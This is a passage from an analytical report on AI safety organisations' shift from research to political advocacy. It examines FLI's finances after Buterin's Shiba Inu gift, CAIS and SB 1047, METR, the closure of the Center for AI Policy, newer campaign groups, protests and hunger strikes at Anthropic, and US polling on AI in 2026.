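FLI was never purely a research organisation. Elon Musk's $10 million paid for research by outside academics, but in the 2010s FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons and made *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film about them. After 2021 it did far more advocacy, broadened it to AI in general, and aimed more of it at ordinary voters.

It was also small. Tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show that it received $482,000 in contributions in 2020 and reported no spending on salaries. Open Philanthropy lists a $176,000 grant to it for that year, equal to more than a third of those contributions.

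In 2021, the creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, sent Buterin a huge number of tokens without asking, so they could advertise that he owned half the supply. The tokens rose to a paper value of over $1 billion. According to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (Malwa, 2026), Buterin sold what he could and gave half of the remaining tokens to an Indian medical charity and half to FLI. Very few people traded the coin, so he expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its share before the price collapsed.

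Published accounts put the gift at either about $500 million or about $665 million. Both are roughly right, because they value the gift at different times. The higher figure, which Longterm Wiki gives as $665.8 million, is what the tokens were worth on paper when FLI received them. FLI's 2021 tax filing shows total contributions of $670.5 million and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from selling the donated tokens, FLI got about $542 million for them, which Buterin probably rounded to "roughly $500 million".

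| Year | Contributions received | Spending, including grants | Net assets at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $0.5m | $0.5m | $2.4m |
| 2021 | $670.5m | $16.1m | $537.1m |
| 2022 | $0.02m | $379.0m | $11.6m |
| 2023 | $4.9m | $16.3m | $1.2m |
| 2024 | $21.1m | $17.4m | $5.1m |
| 2025 | $45.2m | $46.2m | $4.3m |

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost $150.8 million on its investments and gave $372.7 million to other charities, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. One grant of $162.6 million set up the Lightcone Foundation, which is a different organisation from Lightcone Infrastructure. Kindora, a database of foundations, dates this grant to 2025, but the foundation's 2022 filing on Siviq shows revenue of $163.3 million, so 2022 must be right.

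The Lightcone Foundation has since provided nearly all of FLI's contributions. In 2025 it gave $45.20 million of the $45.23 million that FLI received, according to Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, and all other donors gave about $37,000. In 2024 it gave $21.05 million, in a grant that Kindora lists under the wrong year. That grant and the $85,000 that FLI reports from individual and new donors add up almost exactly to FLI's contributions for that year.

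FLI's own leaders in practice control the foundation that provides 99 per cent of its income. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, leads the foundation, and FLI's executive director sits on its board. Without those ties, the 99 per cent figure would make FLI look like the most dependent organisation in the field.

### From a pause letter to television adverts

FLI had Buterin's money for all of 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only on 30 November, so that year gives some idea of what money did without much public attention. The money paid for policy specialists before most voters had heard of the technology. FLI's spending on salaries rose from about $190,000 in 2021 to $2.1 million in 2022, and its best-paid staff in 2022 included a director of policy and a director of US and international policy.

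More than 33,000 people signed FLI's pause letter of March 2023. FLI's spending on programmes, excluding grants, rose only 6 per cent that year, and a much poorer organisation with the same contacts could have published the same letter. The letter's success depended far more on its timing than on FLI's budget.

FLI's later campaigns did require a lot of money. It spent about $1.9 million on media and outreach in 2024, judging by the percentages in Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, and $5.8 million on marketing and communications in 2025. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation with a budget of up to $8 million, which began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026) explained in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that political committees opposed to regulation were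 spending heavily on that year's elections. FLI has also paid media creators and held a meeting in Washington for more than 650 supporters.

Public opinion seems to have influenced what these campaigns say. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, which found that the public worries less about extinction from AI than about job losses and harm to human relationships. The adverts for Protect What's Human are about pride in skilled work and fathers who teach their sons. The launch announcement quoted a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using an AI chatbot. In March, FLI agreed to help Florida's state agencies train crisis counsellors to deal with harm from AI companions.

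These subjects are some way from the extreme risks that FLI was founded to reduce. A sympathetic reading is that FLI kept its aim but argued from harms that voters already cared about, since a law requiring companies to test their products could reduce both kinds of harm. FLI also still campaigned directly on its original concern, with a statement against building superintelligence. Its declaration of "pro-human" principles covered both kinds of harm. When FLI polled Americans on the principles, 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 77 per cent that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, according to Future of Life Institute (2026). Coalition partners can also pull a group towards popular subjects, and endorsers of the principles ranged from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader.

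FLI's largest expense is still grants to other organisations, which made up $26.7 million of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025. Funding lists show only eight grants, totalling $7.1 million. Some grantees are advocacy groups, so the accounts don't show how much of the grant money funded research.

### Buterin's objection and the limits of a gift

On 13 March 2026, Buterin wrote on X that his donation did not mean he agreed with what FLI had become. He recalled that in 2021 it had shown him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work to promote peace and improve public knowledge. It had since gone through "an internal pivot" towards cultural and political action. He had raised his concerns with FLI privately several times before making them public.

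Buterin objected mainly to the method. In a passage quoted in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*, he argued that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can easily backfire and can produce solutions that are both authoritarian and fragile. His example was the attempt to prevent biological attacks by building refusals into AI models and DNA-making machines. People can get around such safeguards, and he feared that supporters of the safeguards would then want to ban open-source AI, and eventually to help one trusted company dominate the world. He added that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, even though those agencies can be a source of the danger. He preferred to fund defensive technology, and had recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and related systems.

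He still supported some of FLI's work. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes him calling the pro-human declaration a "very good philosophical path forward", and he also approved of FLI's research on how to stop AI from concentrating power.

FLI did not immediately answer questions from the news site CoinDesk, and the fullest version of its defence comes from Buterin himself. He said FLI had told him that general AI was advancing quickly and that FLI had to act forcefully to match the lobbying budgets of the big AI companies. Hardin gave a similar reason when he announced the February campaign, so Buterin seems to have represented at least that part fairly.

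Buterin has described the plan's subjects and general aims but not its methods, so his account does not settle whether FLI broke with it. FLI continued to fund research on nuclear war, so it did not drop every subject except AI. But its spending on publicity rose sharply, which supports his view that its methods had changed. He might have paid more attention to methods in 2021 if he had expected the gift to be worth twenty times as much.

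FLI calls Buterin's donation of several hundred million dollars "unconditional" and says that it helps to guarantee FLI's independence. It says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, but that another donor, Jaan Tallinn, can influence its positions because he has sat on its board since it was founded.

A donor who makes an outright gift gives up their most useful power, the power to stop giving. Suppose Buterin had instead promised $45 million a year for twelve years, about the same sum, and could end the payments at any time. FLI would have had a strong reason to listen to his private complaints, and it might never have launched the campaign. He would then have been steering FLI, even if he had turned out to be right about the campaign's dangers. Because he had already given the money, he could only try to persuade FLI, refuse to give it more, or embarrass it in public.

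This freedom also lets FLI's leaders continue with a mistaken strategy for years, because neither a disappointed donor nor a lack of small gifts would stop them. An organisation that depends on yearly grants, by contrast, has to convince somebody outside it that its work is worth funding. Buterin's complaint is good evidence that he did not steer FLI towards politics, but his money made political work on this scale possible, as resource mobilisation theory would predict. FLI's leaders chose the direction, and public attention affected the timing and the message.

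### CAIS adds lobbying to research

CAIS is harder to interpret because it had little history before ChatGPT. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded it in San Francisco in 2022. It did technical research and tried to attract more people to the field, for example with courses, a fellowship for philosophers and free computing power for outside researchers.

CAIS was about a year old in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that cost little and made the organisation famous. The statement included no call to pass a law or stop a project, which helps to explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it along with hundreds of scientists.

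CAIS then moved into lawmaking through its 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, meaning they help develop and promote it. The Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Governor Newsom later vetoed it.

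CAIS kept doing research after it took up advocacy, unlike MIRI, which replaced one with the other. In 2025 CAIS and the company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models. Because the charity did the research and the Action Fund did the lobbying, each could grow without taking money from the other.

CAIS's history best supports an explanation based on opportunity. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so CAIS could have spent it on research alone. CAIS may have known what its main funder cared about and chosen a statement to suit it, but no public document shows whether it did. However, a group trying mainly to please rich technology donors would have been unwise to sponsor SB 1047, which many investors and AI companies opposed. By November 2026, CAIS was also organising a statement against Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the first one.

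Another possibility is that CAIS's founders wanted to influence governments from the start and began with research because nobody in government was listening yet. CAIS was only a year old when it turned to advocacy, so it had few earlier plans that could show otherwise.

### METR stays with measurement

METR, a research group in Berkeley, did not turn to advocacy during the same years. It started in 2022 as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and became independent at the end of 2023. It tests what AI models can do without human help. In 2025 it published a widely quoted measure of AI progress, based on how long a task takes a skilled person and whether a model can complete it.

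In 2024, METR was promised about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors. Journalists and officials often cite METR's results. METR used its growth to do more measurement rather than to hire lobbyists or buy adverts, which suggests that attention and money aren't enough to turn a research group into a campaigning one.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that MIRI's leaders had concluded that technical work would not succeed in time, while METR's staff had not given up on theirs. Public attention can also increase the demand for research as well as for advocacy. In 2023, companies and governments suddenly wanted to know how dangerous the latest models were, which gave METR's technical work a use that MIRI's lacked.

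Access to AI companies may influence an organisation's decision to campaign as much as its beliefs do. METR needs the companies to let it test their models, sometimes before release, and it could lose that access if it campaigned to shut them down. MIRI had no such access to lose. This kind of dependence doesn't appear in grant records, and METR could be subject to it even if it took no money from the companies.

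METR is also an imperfect comparison. It avoided public and legislative advocacy, but it has advised companies on their policies for when to stop or slow down for safety reasons, which is advocacy in the broad sense.

### Choosing the cases by their outcome

This comparison includes MIRI, FLI and CAIS because they turned to advocacy, or did much more of it. Their histories are useful for studying how such a turn happens, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it does. If 50 research groups had received the same attention in 2023 and 47 of them had not changed, these three histories would look the same. One contrasting case shows that the turn was not inevitable, but not how common it was.

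MIRI and FLI were also unusually independent of funders. Both received the largest gifts in their history in 2021, from people who had made money in cryptocurrency, and neither needed a funder's approval when public attention arrived. Most other research groups may have wanted to do more advocacy but felt they could not risk their grants, or they may have been happy with research. The histories of two rich groups cannot show which is true. Groups that needed to renew a grant in 2023 would be much better evidence.

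The three organisations are also not independent of one another. MIRI said CAIS's statement was one of the events that made it more hopeful about policy. Buterin gave to both MIRI and FLI in 2021, and Tallinn has been a major donor to MIRI and a board member of FLI. If FLI's letter made CAIS's statement easier to publish, and the statement then encouraged MIRI, a single burst of attention spread through a small network. In that case, counting three separate responses would exaggerate the evidence.

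All three also have an interest in describing their choices as principled. MIRI's explanation is the most credible, because Soares admitted in 2020 that its research programme had failed, long before advocacy was fashionable, and because its financial accounts show that it spent down its savings to follow the new plan. For FLI, the best evidence would be the roadmap it gave Buterin in 2021 and its board's papers from before and after the gift, which would help show how much political work it had intended to do before it had the money.

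## New campaigns and the dispute over paying for research or advocacy

MIRI and FLI had enough money to take up advocacy without first persuading a funder. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress, depended on its next grant, and it closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. Two of its former staff, including its executive director, have written at length about how funders treat advocacy. They know the subject well, but they also lost their jobs for lack of funding, so their testimony deserves most weight when it goes against their interests or can be checked.

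### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

For two years the Center urged Congress to pass laws strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction. It mainly proposed a licensing system, in which independent auditors would test the most advanced models, and emergency powers for the government. Congress was unlikely to pass such ambitious laws, so the Center also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and companies' safety plans. Its staff met with congressional aides more than 400 times, and its eight briefings reached over 150 aides.

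Those numbers measure effort, and the evidence of the Center's influence is weaker. In three cases, congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills, such as wider powers for a safety office. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom the Center had endorsed, later questioned the heads of AI companies in language similar to its candidate survey. One of the two former staff admitted that nobody really knew how much difference the Center had made.

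This employee at first assumed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but became less sure after talking to people familiar with them. Several of those people thought the Center's own shortcomings mattered more. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. This is the most credible part of the account, because the employee was campaigning for more advocacy funding and had good reason to leave it out.

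The employee still thought that funders demanded more of advocacy groups than of research groups. But only a few refused to fund advocacy at all, and the employee knew of none that had rejected the Center without at least briefly considering it. SFF had supported the Center more than once.

Open Philanthropy gave another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, $3 million in August 2024, a few months before turning the Center down, and SFF's 2025 round supported six groups that mainly lobby or campaign. A general refusal to pay for advocacy therefore can't explain the closure. Funders may have objected to the Center's managers, or they may have preferred groups with more modest demands, as outside donors to the civil rights movement did. According to the former employee, no remaining advocacy group was drafting laws as strong as the Center's.

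A successor could help settle this. The Center left a package of internal documents for anyone who wants to try again. If a better-run group with the same demands finds funding easily, the Center's mistakes were probably the main cause, but if it doesn't, the demands were probably part of the problem.

### The case for advocacy

The Center's executive director made the fullest argument for advocacy in a series of posts in 2025. The director argued that Congress can overrule even the largest companies and that its laws last long enough to matter, but estimated that a typical congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A proposal in a research paper is therefore unlikely to become law unless somebody drafts it as a bill, explains it to aides and keeps following up with them.

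The series lists eleven policies that academics had proposed, often several years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or taken to lawmakers. The director also estimated that three people were researching US AI governance for every one doing advocacy. If the field lacks drafting and lobbying, a usable draft of one of those eleven policies could add much more than a twelfth proposal.

Anyone can check the list by searching for bills that contain the eleven policies. The claim that the field has too many researchers is harder to test, because it depends on whether those policies would work and how much time is left to improve them.

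Advocates make a similar argument about technical research. A company can ignore a safer training method that is slow or expensive, but a law can require every company to use it. On this view, Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution will reduce the danger only if companies adopt what Resolution discovers, and competition discourages them from doing so.

The director argued that funders prefer research because most grantmakers used to be researchers. To test this, the director looked up the public biographies of AI safety staff at five large funders. One person clearly had experience in political advocacy, five were close calls, and ten had a little, such as internships. Counting each close call as half an advocate and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one gives 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5 advocates. A similar calculation gives 19 researchers, or nearly four for every advocate.

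The weights are guesses, but they don't change the basic finding. The ratio falls to 2.2 if all five close calls count as advocates and rises to 8.6 if they all count as researchers. The census can't show that grantmakers' backgrounds caused their decisions, because a donor who already believed in research would both hire researchers and fund research. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert that June. If the director is right, both organisations should have moved towards advocacy since then, even though their donors stayed the same.

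In 2026, another writer, who offers to advise donors, urged people planning to give to a research charity to give to a 501(c)(4) instead. The writer argued that research had plenty of money, while many institutions could not easily pay for lobbying. The tax advantage of giving to a charity has also shrunk, because since 2026 US donors have been unable to deduct the part of their yearly giving that falls below 0.5 per cent of their income. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction, so a gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the same as one to a charity. A donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity can still save about $341,000 in tax.

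### The case for research

Funders mostly explain their choices in private, so some of the best-known arguments for funding research come from advocates describing why funders turned them down. These advocates may give a weak version of a view they reject. The case for funding research is still strong, and some of the evidence for it comes from the advocates' own plans.

Campaigners need research to design policies that work. The Center's licensing system relied on auditors to tell dangerous models from safe ones, which they can do only if researchers have developed good tests. California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A limit like that misses more and more dangerous models as training becomes cheaper, and lawmakers need research to find a better one. Humans in Control, a grassroots group that wants an international agreement against building AI that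 people cannot control, concedes that public pressure won't be enough and says an agreement also requires policy development and technical work on verification.

Research also gives advocates evidence to show politicians. Without it, they have to ask politicians to trust a forecast. The Center for AI Policy once invited AI safety teams from across the United States to demonstrate risks to congressional staff, and Representative Bill Foster attended. METR's measurements give journalists and officials similar evidence.

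Failed advocacy can also do more harm than failed research, which usually wastes only its own budget. A failed campaign can leave a bad law in place for years or turn AI safety into one party's cause, which harms every other group in the field, including those that opposed the campaign. Some funders also fear that a weak group will use up the little time congressional aides have for AI. The former employee of the Center doubted this, because Foster attended other AI safety events after the demonstrations, but agreed that the danger of backlash justified a higher standard for advocacy.

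Few teams can meet that standard. The Center's director had degrees in political science and law but still relied on staff with at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill. A funder can ask other scientists to judge a research group's papers, but much of a lobbyist's work is confidential, so the funder has to trust the people doing it. The Center's hiring problems are an example of what can go wrong.

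But past funding may have caused the shortage of advocates. In 2025, the former employee counted more than ten fellowships that trained AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy. One British lobbyist with five or six years' experience reported finding only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in up to a year of looking. If other lobbyists have had the same trouble, the field lacks both advocates and jobs for them, and funders may have to wait a long time for capable teams to appear.

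In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, identifies the field's best assets as the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and worries that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Commentators do well in debates where expertise counts, so Leicht has an interest here too. The employee who dissented from MIRI's new strategy similarly preferred expert argument.

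Among funders, Coefficient Giving has backed research most heavily, though it also funds policy institutes.

### The forecast behind the disagreement

A donor's calculation shows why more facts about budgets may not end the argument. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) compares a gift to alignment research with a gift to policy work. It likens funding research to voting in an election, where one vote matters only if it breaks a tie. An extra dollar for research makes a difference only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of the cost of solving alignment.

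The author guessed that a solution would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. If both numbers were certain, a donation to research would be useless. But either could be wrong by a large factor, so spending could turn out to be close to the cost, and the donation's value comes from that chance.

Using inputs the author called "made-up numbers", the model estimated that policy work did about three times as much good per dollar as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. But research did more good per dollar if the chance of solving alignment without government help was close to 50 per cent. The author had chosen policy before building the model, and admitted that they would have changed the model if it had given a different answer.

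The calculation is therefore poor evidence about where to give, but it shows that the choice depends mainly on how likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. Even a complete record of grants and lobbying meetings would not settle that question. Someone who thinks researchers have an even chance should usually pay for research, and someone who thinks they have almost none should pay for attempts to slow AI down. MIRI gave this pessimism about research as the reason for its own change of direction.

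### How little advocacy receives

Some claims in this dispute are about money and can be checked. The former employee of the Center put advocacy's share of AI safety funding at under 3 per cent. Three per cent of the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025 is $17 million. SFF's grants that year included $3.9 million for advocacy groups, or $10.1 million with the mixed cases. FLI and MIRI spent another $9.6 million on publicity and outreach. The higher SFF figure includes a grant to MIRI. If that grant is counted only once, the total is between $13.5 million and $18.1 million, or 2.4 to 3.2 per cent of the $566 million.

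This estimate mixes grants with spending and leaves out anonymous gifts and most of Coefficient's policy grants. Even so, it suggests that 3 per cent is about right for a narrow definition of advocacy and too low for one that includes policy institutes.

The writer who advised donors to support 501(c)(4)s made a bigger mistake, reporting that only three of Coefficient's 158 AI grants in 2025 were for policy work. A reader quickly named five more policy grantees that had received over $1 million each, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. The writer accepted the correction, having searched Coefficient's database for the word "policy", which is missing from the entries for many policy grants. The correction didn't undermine the writer's more careful claim that Coefficient gives very little to groups free to lobby without limit. The only large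 exception the writer found was the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a round-up of campaign groups published on 25 November, Vael Gates (2026) calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, "given its urgency and potential". Gates founded Humans in Control and used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, so this view is informed but not neutral. Most of the groups in the round-up wrote their own descriptions, and nobody verified them independently.

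Budgets could show whether grassroots groups get less money than any other part of the field. Calling them "underfunded" also means that more money would achieve more there than elsewhere, which depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives and how much a popular movement can do. Gates thinks the time left to slow AI down is probably short and that new money would be useful within weeks.

Gates also claims that groups short of money can develop a "scarcity mindset" and fail to act when they could have been ambitious. This resembles anticipation, except that the group gives up on a plan because it expects no funding at all, regardless of any particular funder's preferences. Researchers could test this by comparing a group's plans from before and after its first large gift. If Gates is right, the later plans should include bolder projects that staff had already discussed, not just more of the same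 work.

### The newer campaigns

| Campaign | Began | Main method | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encode | 2020 | Lobbying by young people | State and federal laws on AI |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Protests and local chapters | A halt to training the most powerful systems |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Briefings for lawmakers and online videos | Preventing extinction from superintelligence |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Civil disobedience | An end to the development of superhuman AI |
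| Humans in Control | January 2026 | Teams of volunteers | An international agreement against uncontrollable AI |
| Firebell | November 2026 | Members who warn other people | Public recognition of an emergency |

ControlAI has the clearest published results. In a pilot campaign, it wrote to members of both houses of the British Parliament without an introduction. It met 70 of them, and 31 agreed to publicly oppose the development of superintelligence. It has since briefed more than 250 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. Public statements of support are easy to verify, but politicians risk little by making them. A better test is whether the 31 vote for restrictions that companies in their constituencies oppose.

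In 2026, ControlAI was accepting only donations of $100,000 or more. PauseAI was in a weaker position. A reader of its funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, pointed out that PauseAI had money only until October and asked whether it had told its volunteers. The reader added that local chapters mostly run themselves, so some protests could continue without paid staff. A research institute that lost its main grant would have no volunteer chapters to continue its work.

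PauseAI also has critics among people who share its fears. One commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* said that PauseAI, especially its American branch, was probably doing more harm than good. The commenter was seeking donors for another organisation and so competing with PauseAI for the same readers' money.

Humans in Control has a 501(c)(3) for education and volunteer training and a 501(c)(4) for dealing with candidates. Its paid organisers train volunteers, who recruit and lead their own teams. The group concentrates on states that vote early in the presidential primaries, and it wants whoever wins the 2028 election to act on AI early in 2029. In August, Gates handed over to Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and had much more experience of this kind of work. The group accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top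 executives. It says it's too early to know whether its volunteers will stay and build teams that can run without close supervision.

Firebell is still mostly a plan. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) proposes a group whose members endorse a short statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, then "make noise" about it. They might talk to relatives, write to politicians or ring actual bells outside AI companies. Grace hopes a single statement will keep the message from drifting, a sensible concern given FLI's turn towards more popular subjects.

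Humans in Control and Firebell are weak tests of resource mobilisation theory, because donors' wealth and public concern were both rising in 2026. Their founders say they saw a gap or an emergency, but founders rarely say they started a group because money had become available.

### Expert persuasion or a mass movement

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the field's traditional focus on well-placed people the "inside game". It quotes a Social Change Lab report that found most advocacy "disconnected from broader public energy". The newer campaigns are trying to change that, and experienced advocates disagree about whether they should.

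In Transformer, three people who work on public outreach argue for broader appeals. Alex McCoy builds left-wing coalitions for Humans First, an organisation with a conservative, populist sister group. McCoy thinks that AI safety can't match AI companies' money or political influence unless it joins forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance or data centres. John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, thinks extinction is the main danger but wants to reach people through those issues. Akshyae Singh co-founded a programme that trains online video makers to talk about AI risk. All three would gain if donors paid for more outreach.

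Leicht replies that a movement trying to address everyone's complaints may drop extinction risk, which ought to be its main concern. A temporary ban on data centres can attract many supporters and still be bad policy. McCoy answers that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and will listen to whichever groups organise.

McCoy and Leicht could both be right. If a coalition won a law that protects children from chatbots but requires nothing of companies that build superintelligence, McCoy could point to new allies for the next bill, and Leicht could say the law did nothing about the main danger. To judge between them, somebody would have to follow a coalition through several bills and see whether its demands about extreme risks survive the negotiations.

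They also disagree about partisanship. Many funders worry that support from one party will turn the other against AI safety. On 30 November, the LessWrong user garrison (2026) argued in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that this fear is mistaken when an issue is popular. President Trump backed down over tariffs and the occupation of Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. On this view, donors should fund groups on both the left and the right.

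These examples concern policies that voters already cared about. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet see the issue as extremely important. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that Coefficient funds. If he is right about how much voters care, a politician could still reject AI safety as the other party's cause without losing many votes, and garrison's examples would be a poor guide.

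### Hunger strikes and civil disobedience

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, AI researchers and local residents protested at its San Francisco headquarters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Police arrested some of the demonstrators (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside the same building.

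Callender wanted Anthropic to stop working on AI that improves itself. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reports that the other demands included ending all AI training and spending at least 80 per cent of Anthropic's cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Anthropic could end the strike by meeting any one of eight conditions, one of which was a public warning that AI might kill everyone. A company might conceivably publish such a warning, but it could not survive giving up 80 per cent of its revenue.

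In an earlier hunger strike in 2025, Guido Reichstadter, who helped to found Stop AI, spent 30 days outside Anthropic's offices taking only vitamins and electrolytes, while others protested at Google DeepMind in London. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the protest, but neither company responded.

People in the field disagreed about whether hunger strikes were worthwhile. One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* thought such protests mostly reach people who already agree, harm the striker and encourage others to copy them. The press coverage counts against the first claim, though nobody measured whether it changed any reader's mind. Another commenter thought critics were too quick to call hunger strikes useless, because there was little strong evidence either way. Others objected that nobody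 should risk their life without a careful account of how the strike would change a company's behaviour.

On 2 December, the tenth day of Callender's strike, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years may still decide against breaking the law, because they expect a blockade to do no good or to make the companies look reasonable.

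Violence has made the more cautious groups even warier. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, Transformer reports, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of intimidation. Before the attack, CAIS had hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words.

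Funders may add to this caution. SFF's limit on inflammatory work, for example, gives groups hoping for a grant a reason to avoid confrontation. But fear of funders can't be the whole explanation. FLI and MIRI had enough money of their own to ignore such rules, yet neither made civil disobedience part of its strategy, although Soares spoke at a protest march in March 2026.

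## What surveys and experiments show about public attention

Campaigners use protests, books and television adverts to make the public think about AI. By autumn 2026, most Americans already agreed with them that AI was advancing too fast and needed stricter rules. Far fewer treated it as an important reason to vote for one candidate over another. Changing people's opinions and raising an issue's salience, or how much it matters to them, call for different messages, so AI safety organisations need to know whether agreement or salience is lacking before they decide how to spend their money.

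### What Americans thought about AI in autumn 2026

Four national polling organisations asked about AI within three weeks of one another. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research centre. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers fears for human survival, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives that survey's dates and sample. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for the *Economist*. Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes their main finding, and 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), in Chinese, gives the details.

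| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
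| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | US adults | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | Does the Trump administration take the risks of AI seriously enough? | 57% no |

The 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival include people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The question was also about what future systems could "potentially" do, so even someone who thinks the danger is remote could say they were concerned. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a better guide to how many people strongly fear this outcome.

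In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Concern about jobs was the most widespread. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 per cent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 73 per cent for large companies and 60 per cent for illegal immigration. In the same poll, 62 per cent worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

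Support for stopping AI development was much weaker than support for slowing it down. Given four options, 47 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same preference. Opposition rises when pollsters ask about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, in which 58 per cent opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Many of those voters may have found such AI easier to oppose because they didn't expect to see it soon.

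The most encouraging result for AI safety organisations comes from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Forty-eight per cent picked independent experts outside government and the industry, against 33 per cent for a new federal agency and 21 per cent for AI companies. This fits Leicht's view that expert credibility is one of the field's best assets. However, respondents may not have been thinking of institutes that depend on one or two billionaires, and the poll didn't test whether they would trust an expert less after learning who funded the work.

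### How much AI mattered to voters

Pollsters measure salience in several ways, and the results for AI differ enormously. In the strictest test, Gallup's interviewers ask every month, without offering any choices, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in July, and people could name more than one problem. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so answers about it would mostly fall under "advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, that category never rose above 1 per cent between March and September 2026, or about 12 people in a sample the size of July's.

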